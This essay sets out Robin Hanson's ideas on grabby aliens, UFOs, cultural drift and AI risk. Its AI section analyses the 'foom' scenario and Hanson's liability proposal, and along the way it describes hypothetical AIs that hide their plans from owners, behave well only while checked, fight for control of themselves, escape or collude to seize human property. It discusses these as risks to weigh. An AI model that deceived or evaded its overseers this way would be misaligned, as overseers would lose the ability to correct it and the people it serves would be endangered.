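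Other readers doubt that many people would go. The voyage would be slow and dangerous, news from home would arrive years late, and the home system would probably never recover the expense. Large states have also chosen to stop expanding. Ming China sent great fleets as far as East Africa, then turned inward and even moved communities away from its coast. Rome's emperors feared generals who became rich and popular through conquest.

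These examples show that a central power can give up expansion without outside force, but neither China nor Rome could stop other states from sailing or conquering. Most people's reluctance to leave is also weak evidence that humanity will stay home, since Hanson's argument requires only a few who want to go. High costs are a better objection, because if colonies are so expensive that the reproduction number stays below one, civilizations will remain quiet even without a world government.

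### Could a ban last?

If one defector is enough, a ban has to be almost perfect. A reader noted that thousands of people a year escape even from North Korea. A starship would be much harder to hide than a person crossing a border, but the government would have to keep finding every attempt. For a ban to have an even chance of lasting half a billion years, its risk of failing in any year could be no more than about one in 700 million. Ancient Egypt, one reader's example of the longest-lasting civilization, survived three or four thousand years.

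Hanson's other views make such stability harder to believe. He thinks large organizations rot and cultures decay without competition, and a world government would have no competitors. When a reader called this a contradiction, Hanson apparently replied that a stable government "might only appear after many cycles of the rise and fall of civilization".

But each cycle also gives someone a chance to leave. Suppose that in any cycle the chance of a permanent ban is a and the chance of a successful departure is b. The ban comes first with probability a/(a + b). For only one civilization in a hundred to expand, a must be 99 times as large as b. Hanson gives no reason to expect a ratio that high. He argues that a government could last more easily once innovation ends, because it would no longer have to adapt to new technology. But he thinks innovation could continue for up to ten million years,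 which leaves plenty of time for a ship to leave first.

In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson worries that futarchy, a form of government he invented, could improve the ban's chances. Under futarchy, people choose measurable goals, then use prediction markets, where traders bet on outcomes, to help choose policies. A world futarchy might be far more competent than any present government. If its goal were to preserve itself and please its residents, it might be very good at suppressing rivals.

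### UFOs and a shared origin

Hanson has described what a civilization that chose restraint might look like, as a possible explanation for UFOs. Such a civilization would have to be nearby, but if one civilization in a hundred turns grabby, the Milky Way has probably never held another like ours that arose independently. Hanson therefore supposes that the aliens share our origin.

In this scenario, life began on a rare planet that he calls Eden and then reached the crowded stellar nursery where the Sun and many other stars formed. Rocks carried life to planets around most of the young stars. One of these planets produced an advanced civilization long before Earth did. That civilization banned its own expansion, noticed simple life on Earth and sent visitors to wait here so they could stop us from expanding too. The visitors let people glimpse them but never explain themselves.

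On *Overcoming Bias* in June 2021, Hanson gave each of four events a chance of at least 10 percent, assuming that the earlier ones had happened:

1. Life from elsewhere seeded Earth in the Sun's nursery.
2. A sibling star produced a long-lived advanced civilization long before now.
3. That civilization prevented its own expansion and sent visitors here to prevent ours.
4. The visitors cause or allow encounters like those in UFO reports.

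Multiplying the four gives a prior probability of at least one in 10,000. A prior is an estimate made before weighing the evidence, in this case the details of the sightings. With a prior of one in 10,000, that evidence would have to be about 10,000 times as likely under the alien explanation as under the alternatives (error, hoax or a secret human project) to reach even odds. Hanson judges hoaxes and aliens the most likely explanations for the hardest cases, but claims no special expertise on that evidence.

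Hanson compares the problem to a trial for attempted murder. The chance that one particular person tries to kill another in a given hour is less than one in a trillion, yet courts accept testimony that it happened. But courts know from long experience that people commit murder and what evidence it leaves, whereas nobody has comparable experience of aliens.

The fourth number has drawn the most criticism. Hanson defends it by saying that human societies often seem to act against their own interests, so we shouldn't expect to predict what aliens would do. A reader answered that this ignorance should make any one pattern of behavior less likely, because the probability must be divided among many possibilities. That seems right, although "somewhat evasive" covers more than one pattern. The final figure also depends heavily on the guesses. If each event had a 1 percent chance, the product would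 be one in 100 million. Vinding (2023) also cites siblings of this kind as a reason not to start from an extremely low prior in *Can we confidently dismiss the existence of near aliens?*

The scenario fits poorly with Hanson's argument about colonies. If a home government can't control distant colonies, the visitors should have stopped obeying theirs long ago. If they have obeyed its ban for millions of years, perhaps colonists could obey a rule too. A small outpost that is forbidden to grow is easier to control than a spreading population, but it would still have to resist the changes Hanson expects in every distant settlement.

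### Cultural drift and falling birth rates

Hanson's recent work concerns a danger much closer to the present. According to his George Mason University profile, *Robin D. Hanson*, he focuses on the worldwide fall in fertility and on "cultural drift" as its underlying cause. By drift he means changes in norms and values without enough selection to remove the harmful ones. The Nothing Human interview, *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, is subtitled with his view that "humanity's superpower is cultural evolution, and we broke it".

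In the past, a culture with harmful norms might shrink, lose a war or copy a more successful neighbor. Hanson argues, in a passage quoted on *Overcoming Bias*, that this process has weakened. Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures gave way to a few hundred national ones and then to a single dominant culture among the world's elites. Cultures now rarely die because people are healthy, rich and at peace, and activists push for large changes that have little to do with survival. The main selection pressure left is the difference in birth rates between groups, which takes centuries to have an effect.

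*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, which reconstructs a talk Hanson gave in 2024, traces the argument to a comparison with biology. He holds that selection between species matters more than selection within them, and likewise for cultures. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that the sea has only about a tenth of all species because its habitats vary less than those on land, and that more evolution happened where species were fragmented. But the same conversation included the counterexample that large cities and integrated economies tend to do better than small ones. Families, firms and religious groups within a global culture still differ and can copy what works, so drift is a serious danger only if this variation and copying are too weak to replace competition between whole cultures.

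The fall in fertility is well supported, but the evidence for it does not show that drift is the cause. Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, report that where lifetime births per woman have fallen low, they have not recovered, and conclude that persistently low fertility is a likely future. Replacing the population takes about 2.1 children per woman. At 1.5, each generation is about 71 percent as large as the one before, and after ten generations births would be down by 97 percent.

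A shrinking population might delay interstellar travel for a long time without preventing it. Groups with many children would make up a growing share of the population, and Hanson expects evolution eventually to produce descendants who want offspring for their own sake. If our civilization falls, he expects another to replace it and also move towards world government. His worst case is a competent government that suppresses rivals while humanity drifts comfortably to extinction. Colonies would protect against that, because distant settlements could develop separate cultures and compete again. Hanson sees the loss of control over colonies as their main benefit, though it also makes them frightening.

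Critics object that a culture's success at spreading does not make it good. A civilization could fill the galaxy while its people became less free and worse off, and one that stayed home could be a good place to live. A defender on *Overcoming Bias* replies that Hanson also fears for values he cherishes, such as open inquiry, which might not survive a collapse. In another short reply, someone who appears to be Hanson writes that anything people want to last "must be mixed into an adaptive package". That is a reason to attach good values to successful cultures, but it does not guarantee that the fastest-spreading cultures will have them.

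## Hanson's case against AI doom

Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky once shared the blog *Overcoming Bias*, where they held a long debate about AI in 2008. Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk for more than two decades, expects advanced AI to kill everyone. He and Hanson disagreed mostly about foom, a scenario in which one AI system improves itself and very quickly goes from modest ability to dominance over everyone else.

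The dispute reached a much larger audience in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. In *Time*, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide halt to AI research, and ten thousand people signed a petition for a six-month pause. Hanson argued against a pause in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), published in Quillette. He also discussed AI risk publicly that May with the AI forecaster Katja Grace, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, according to *Press/Media on Robin Hanson*.

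### The foom scenario, step by step

In *Foom Liability*, an *Overcoming Bias* post, Hanson describes the scenario as a chain of assumptions:

1. A project sets an AI system to work on improving itself.
2. The system finds a huge improvement, which works across a very wide range of tasks and keeps producing rapid gains over many orders of magnitude.
3. The improvement stays secret.
4. The system becomes an agent that pursues goals across many areas, instead of remaining a tool.
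5. Its goals change radically as it grows.
6. Its owners notice nothing worrying, or fail to act, until it can hide its plans or resist them.
7. It keeps growing, and acts on its new goals in a way that kills everyone.

Hanson accepts that this is logically possible but gives it a probability of "much less than one percent" in the Quillette essay, as quoted in *Linkpost What are reasonable AI fears by Robin Hanson 2023*.

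### Can one system leap ahead of the world?

Hanson's main objection is that a single project is very unlikely to find a secret improvement that is very large and broad. Most innovations are tiny compared with the world economy. Big jumps are rare, and so are technologies that improve many abilities at once or that one project keeps to itself for long. A technology with all three properties should be rarer still.

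In *AI risk, again* (2023), Hanson accepted that history's few great accelerations, the rise of humans, of farming and of industry, may each have come from a single underlying innovation. But these were the three biggest innovations in human history, and each time a large part of the existing world sped up together. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a passage in which he expects another transition sometime in the next few centuries if the pattern continues. It would take about a decade, and afterwards the economy would double every few months instead of every fifteen years.

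Hanson is forecasting rapid change, since an economy that doubles every two months grows 64-fold in a year. But he argues that a decade would give developers plenty of time to find problems through ordinary testing.

In a LessWrong discussion, *I don't get it, seriously I do not understand*, one reader objected that three past transitions are very little evidence for predicting the length of a fourth. Another pointed out that each transition began among few people. A few thousand humans in East Africa gave rise to a population that replaced all other hominids, and the industrial revolution started among a few million people in Britain.

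After debating Hanson, Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, made a related objection in *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis*. Tigers have not prospered along with the human economy because they have little to offer it and evolve far too slowly to keep up. If AIs stop needing human work, the economy could likewise grow and leave people behind.

Hanson and Shapira also disagree about where ability comes from. Hanson credits human success mainly to culture, in which people copy and accumulate one another's innovations. Humans had large brains for around half a million years before progress became rapid. If most of what makes a mind capable comes from outside it, no single mind can easily get far ahead. Shapira thinks individual brains invent and culture only spreads the results. The program AlphaZero learned chess from the rules alone, without human players'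 books and traditions. A very large AI could also pass a discovery between its parts in under a millisecond, so it would not have to wait for ideas to spread.

AlphaZero is good evidence that a machine can do without human culture when the rules are fixed and practice games take little time and computing power. Testing an idea in AI research is harder, because it can take weeks of training on scarce computers. Hanson also expects a vast AI to have trouble coordinating its parts, as large firms do. A LessWrong reader replied that training adjusts every part of a neural network towards one objective, which no chief executive can do to a company's employees.

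### Markets, laws and watchful owners

Hanson expects something like ordinary capitalism rather than foom, with many organizations supplying many AIs and several close competitors in each area. Customers would avoid AIs that misbehave and courts would hold the makers responsible, so the makers would have good reason to keep testing their AIs. The worst failures would resemble military coups or managers stealing from a firm's owners, which are bad for the people involved but rarely threaten the rest of the world.

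AIs would not have to care about us for this to work. In the Quillette essay, Hanson argues that people obey the law mainly because they fear punishment and disapproval. Working adults could try to kill all the retirees and take their savings, but this would be hard to organize and would set a precedent that others could use against the winners. Hanson expects similar fears to restrain AIs.

Shapira answers that laws protect a weak group only while stronger groups choose to uphold them. Fear of setting a precedent may also restrain AIs less than it restrains workers, who expect to retire one day. No AI expects to become human, so AIs might agree to take people's property without putting one another at much risk. Hanson's argument is stronger if AIs differ greatly in power, because the weaker ones would then want to keep rules that protect them too.

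Hanson also expects AIs to think roughly like humans, since developers will design them to fill human roles. Carlsmith (2024), in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, finds that Hanson gives too little argument for this claim. An AI could behave well in a job while having quite different goals, especially if it knows that someone is checking. Hanson replies that humans also deceive when they can get away with it, which is why employers test for deception and watch more closely when conditions change. But these tests may not catch an AI that is much more capable than a human.

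How much this matters depends on when the owners can notice the AI's growth. A commenter on *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* made a good point in Hanson's defense: an AI becomes superintelligent only after it has grown, so superintelligence cannot explain why its owners missed the early growth. The reply was that the AI does not have to outwit its owners at that stage, because developers often do not know what a model can do before training, during it or for some time afterwards. They can find out if growth takes years, but they may not if it happens within a single training run.

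Hanson doubts that capable AIs naturally become agents. This part of his case has held up least well, because companies now build agents on purpose. A reader in the LessWrong discussion of the essay predicted in 2023 that they would. The same reader argued that an AI's goals could be wrong from the start, without changing as it grows.

### Multiplying the assumptions

Shapira says Hanson reaches a figure below 1 percent by multiplying the probabilities of seven independent assumptions. If each has a 50 percent chance of being true, the chance that all seven are true is about 0.8 percent. But the assumptions are not independent. If an AI has improved a thousandfold and its goals conflict with ours, its owners have probably already failed to control it.

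Dropping the assumption about changing goals leaves six. If two of these have a 50 percent chance each, and the other four have a 90 percent chance each once those two are true, the chance that all six are true is about 16 percent. Neither number is a serious forecast. They differ because of how closely the assumptions depend on one another, and multiplying separate guesses leaves that out.

A low probability of foom also doesn't imply a low probability of AI doom. Shapira's argument requires only that AIs become able to defeat humanity before anyone learns to control them, even if that takes decades. Hanson takes some slower dangers seriously. For example, AIs and their owners could suddenly take most of the income, and people who own neither AIs nor the things AIs need might then starve. He suggests that people buy insurance against robots taking most jobs, funded by a worldwide portfolio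 of assets such as hardware, energy and land.

AIs might also gain wealth gradually by exploiting their owners' ignorance, as managers do when shareholders cannot see what they are doing. Hanson says research on this problem does not support the idea that it gets worse as the agent becomes more intelligent than the owner. This is weak reassurance, because economists have never been able to study an agent vastly more intelligent than its employer.

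### AIs as descendants

Hanson thinks much of the fear of AI is really fear of value change. In *Most AI Fear Is Future Fear*, a 2023 *Overcoming Bias* post, he starts from three assumptions that have nothing to do with AI: human cultures can vary enormously, they have changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy over the last 100,000 years, and that pace will probably increase more than 50-fold in the next century or so. He concludes that our descendants will soon have values very different from ours and more power than we have, and that some of us may still be alive then.

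Our descendants were never going to be "aligned" with us. Most people in the past would probably have voted against the changes that produced the present, if they had seen them coming. Hanson worries that people who now clearly see one possible future will vote to stop it, then stop the next big change too, until progress ends. He says this has already happened with nuclear energy.

Hanson sees three main differences between this future and foom. In foom, our successors are made of metal and mathematics instead of flesh, the change happens much faster, and a single AI takes over, which makes older humans less likely to keep their property. He doubts that the first difference matters much and finds foom's assumed speed implausible. But he does not promise that humans would be safe in the gradual version. If each decade brought as much cultural change as a thousand years do now, someone with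 fifty years left to live would see five thousand years' worth and might not be able to count on the new society to respect old investments.

The comparison leaves out what many people fear most. One reader of *Overcoming Bias* objected that all humans die in the foom scenario. Earlier generations lost control of the world to children who usually loved them and rarely killed them. Hanson answers that people who expect far worse from AIs must believe that human descendants would remain much kinder to their elders even after enormous cultural change, and he asks how sure they are of this.

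That is a fair question, but it could lead to the opposite policy. Carlsmith considers what would follow if human values would drift until the future was worthless by our standards. People who care about the future would then have a reason to seek more control over human change too, rather than accept less control over AI. Hanson's argument works best against someone who accepts any change in human values and objects only to machines, though even that person can reasonably object to being killed.

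Hanson is also relaxed about successors because he expects engineers to eventually copy human brains into computers, and he considers these emulations, or "ems", far more human than other AIs. He thinks ems may remain cheaper than other AIs for many important tasks. This hope looks weaker than it did, because nobody has yet emulated a human brain, while other kinds of AI have improved very quickly.

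### Making developers pay

Hanson doesn't want policy to depend on whose estimate of the risk is right. In *Foom Liability* he proposes heavy penalties for near misses, which would do little harm if foom is unlikely and help a great deal if it is likely. Nobody could sue after human extinction, but Hanson expects many near misses for every complete disaster. An AI might try to hide its plans and fail, for example, or escape without being able to do much damage. Penalties in these cases would give developers a reason to prevent the worst case.

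The rule would apply strict liability, under which developers pay for harm however careful they were. Courts already treat dynamite and pet tigers this way, because it is hard to judge how much care is enough. Developers would also need insurance, since the damage could exceed their wealth. The damages would be

D = (M + H) × F^N

where H is the harm to victims, and M (above zero) and F (above one) are numbers that lawmakers choose. N counts how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm: self-improvement, agency, a wide range of tasks, intentional deception, negligent monitoring, greatly changed values, a fight for control of itself, and theft from people other than the owners.

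Suppose that M is $1 million, F is 2 and an AI does $10 million of harm. The developer owes $22 million if one condition contributed and $704 million if six did. Because M is added before the multiplication, even an incident that does little harm becomes expensive for the developer when it closely resembles foom.

Yudkowsky commented that he could see this "actually helping" if countries enforced it worldwide. In *Foom Liability* (2023), Bayesian Investor at first treated the proposal as nearly a total ban on human-level AI, but on reflection preferred it to a pause and suggested that the most ambitious laboratories carry insurance for $10 billion to $100 billion of damage. Insurers and laboratories that stand to lose money would have more reason than politicians to study the risk carefully. Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, also thought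 some liability made sense but said it would not remove the incentives to race towards superintelligence, according to openparliament.ca.

The proposal depends on near misses happening before a catastrophe. If the first AI able to deceive its owners can also defeat them, regulators and courts will have no smaller case to learn from, and insurers will have no price to base a premium on. Yudkowsky expects humanity to get only one attempt at this critical stage. But the rule could prevent lesser accidents either way, and people can support it without settling the argument about foom.

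### The evidence of 2026

In March 2023 Hanson wrote, fairly, that chatbots were very unlike the AI in the foom scenario, which improves itself and acts as an agent with hidden intentions. AI systems are now closer to that description. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that in October its agents completed, without help, an estimated 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those in writing code that serves models to users.

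AI is therefore helping to improve AI, though so far very unevenly. If those tasks were typical of all research, and agents did 46 percent of the work instantly while the rest took as long as before, research would go less than twice as fast. Jones (2026) applies similar reasoning to the whole economy in *AI与我们的经济未来* ("AI and our economic future"). When tasks depend on one another, the ones that only people can do hold back the rest, like the weak links in a chain. Jones expects this to delay the effects of AI, perhaps by decades, but thinks annual growth could exceed 5 percent once AI has automated nearly every weak link.

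Weak links slow a takeoff only while they last, and the success rate of OpenAI's agents doubled in seven months. An AI could also be dangerous without automating the whole economy.

The leading AI companies' models have similar capabilities, as Hanson expected. In November the research group Epoch AI found OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tied on its capabilities index. When Fable 5.2 came out earlier that month, it beat the previous record by five points, about four months of progress at the recent rate. No company's public models are far enough ahead to dominate the others. But these comparisons cover only released models, and a small lead could grow if AI takes over most of the research. Several competing AIs could also all be unsafe.

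Hanson's long timelines have fared worse. In a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he recommended waiting for most problems to appear in substantial form before working on them. According to a summary of the interview, he thought the AI boom then looked much like earlier ones. He later told Shapira that human-level AI could take a century, judging by how slowly machines have replaced human jobs. By contrast, Tabarrok (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, quotes Aaronson, who thinks the Singularity "has already started" but is very unevenly distributed, since he still unloads the dishwasher but never expects to be needed again to prove a theorem.

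Hanson expects job losses to give enough warning, while Shapira thinks that by the time they are obvious it will be too late to respond. AI's progress in mathematics and research supports Shapira on this point. It came well before machines had taken most jobs, so counting jobs would miss much of the change until late.

AI forecasts still differ widely. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects an AI that can match a laboratory's human researchers sometime in 2027 (Wennerberg, 2026, *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*). In response, the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gave a "maybe 20%" chance that misaligned AI will disrupt ordinary life within a year, through death, enslavement or wider damage such as war. In a November debate hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the researcher Ege Erdil was more skeptical, with a median date of 2040 for full automation.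 Erdil still gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

Most of Hanson's confidence rested on very fast self-improvement being a remote possibility, and Erdil's figure makes that hard to accept. The two figures do not directly contradict each other, though, because an intelligence explosion need not kill anyone.

There is no clear sign that Hanson has revised his 2023 estimate, but his emphasis has shifted to cultural drift. In a later interview with Faggella, *A Successor Must be Adaptive*, he warned that a more adaptive successor will probably replace the present world order. This fits his older view of AIs as descendants, which also treats replacement by something different as normal.

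### AI takeover and the empty sky

Some people have proposed that the Great Filter is AI that destroys the civilizations that build it, but the AI would remain. It could use more energy and matter for nearly any large goal, and other stars have plenty of both. The grabby aliens model does not require its civilizations to be alive, and the AI could expand just as visibly as its makers would have, perhaps faster.

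AI could help explain the empty sky only if, after a takeover, it usually stayed where it began, broke down or spread invisibly. To explain much of the filter, one of these outcomes would have to follow almost every takeover. If even one takeover in a thousand led to visible expansion, AI could account for at most three of the filter's twenty or so powers of ten.

This is no reason to think AI is safe. Suppose one person believes that half of all civilizations at our stage lose control to AI, and another believes that one in a hundred do. If the AIs expand as readily as their makers would have, both should expect to see the same number of expanding civilizations, so the empty sky gives neither a reason to change their mind about what AI will do to us.
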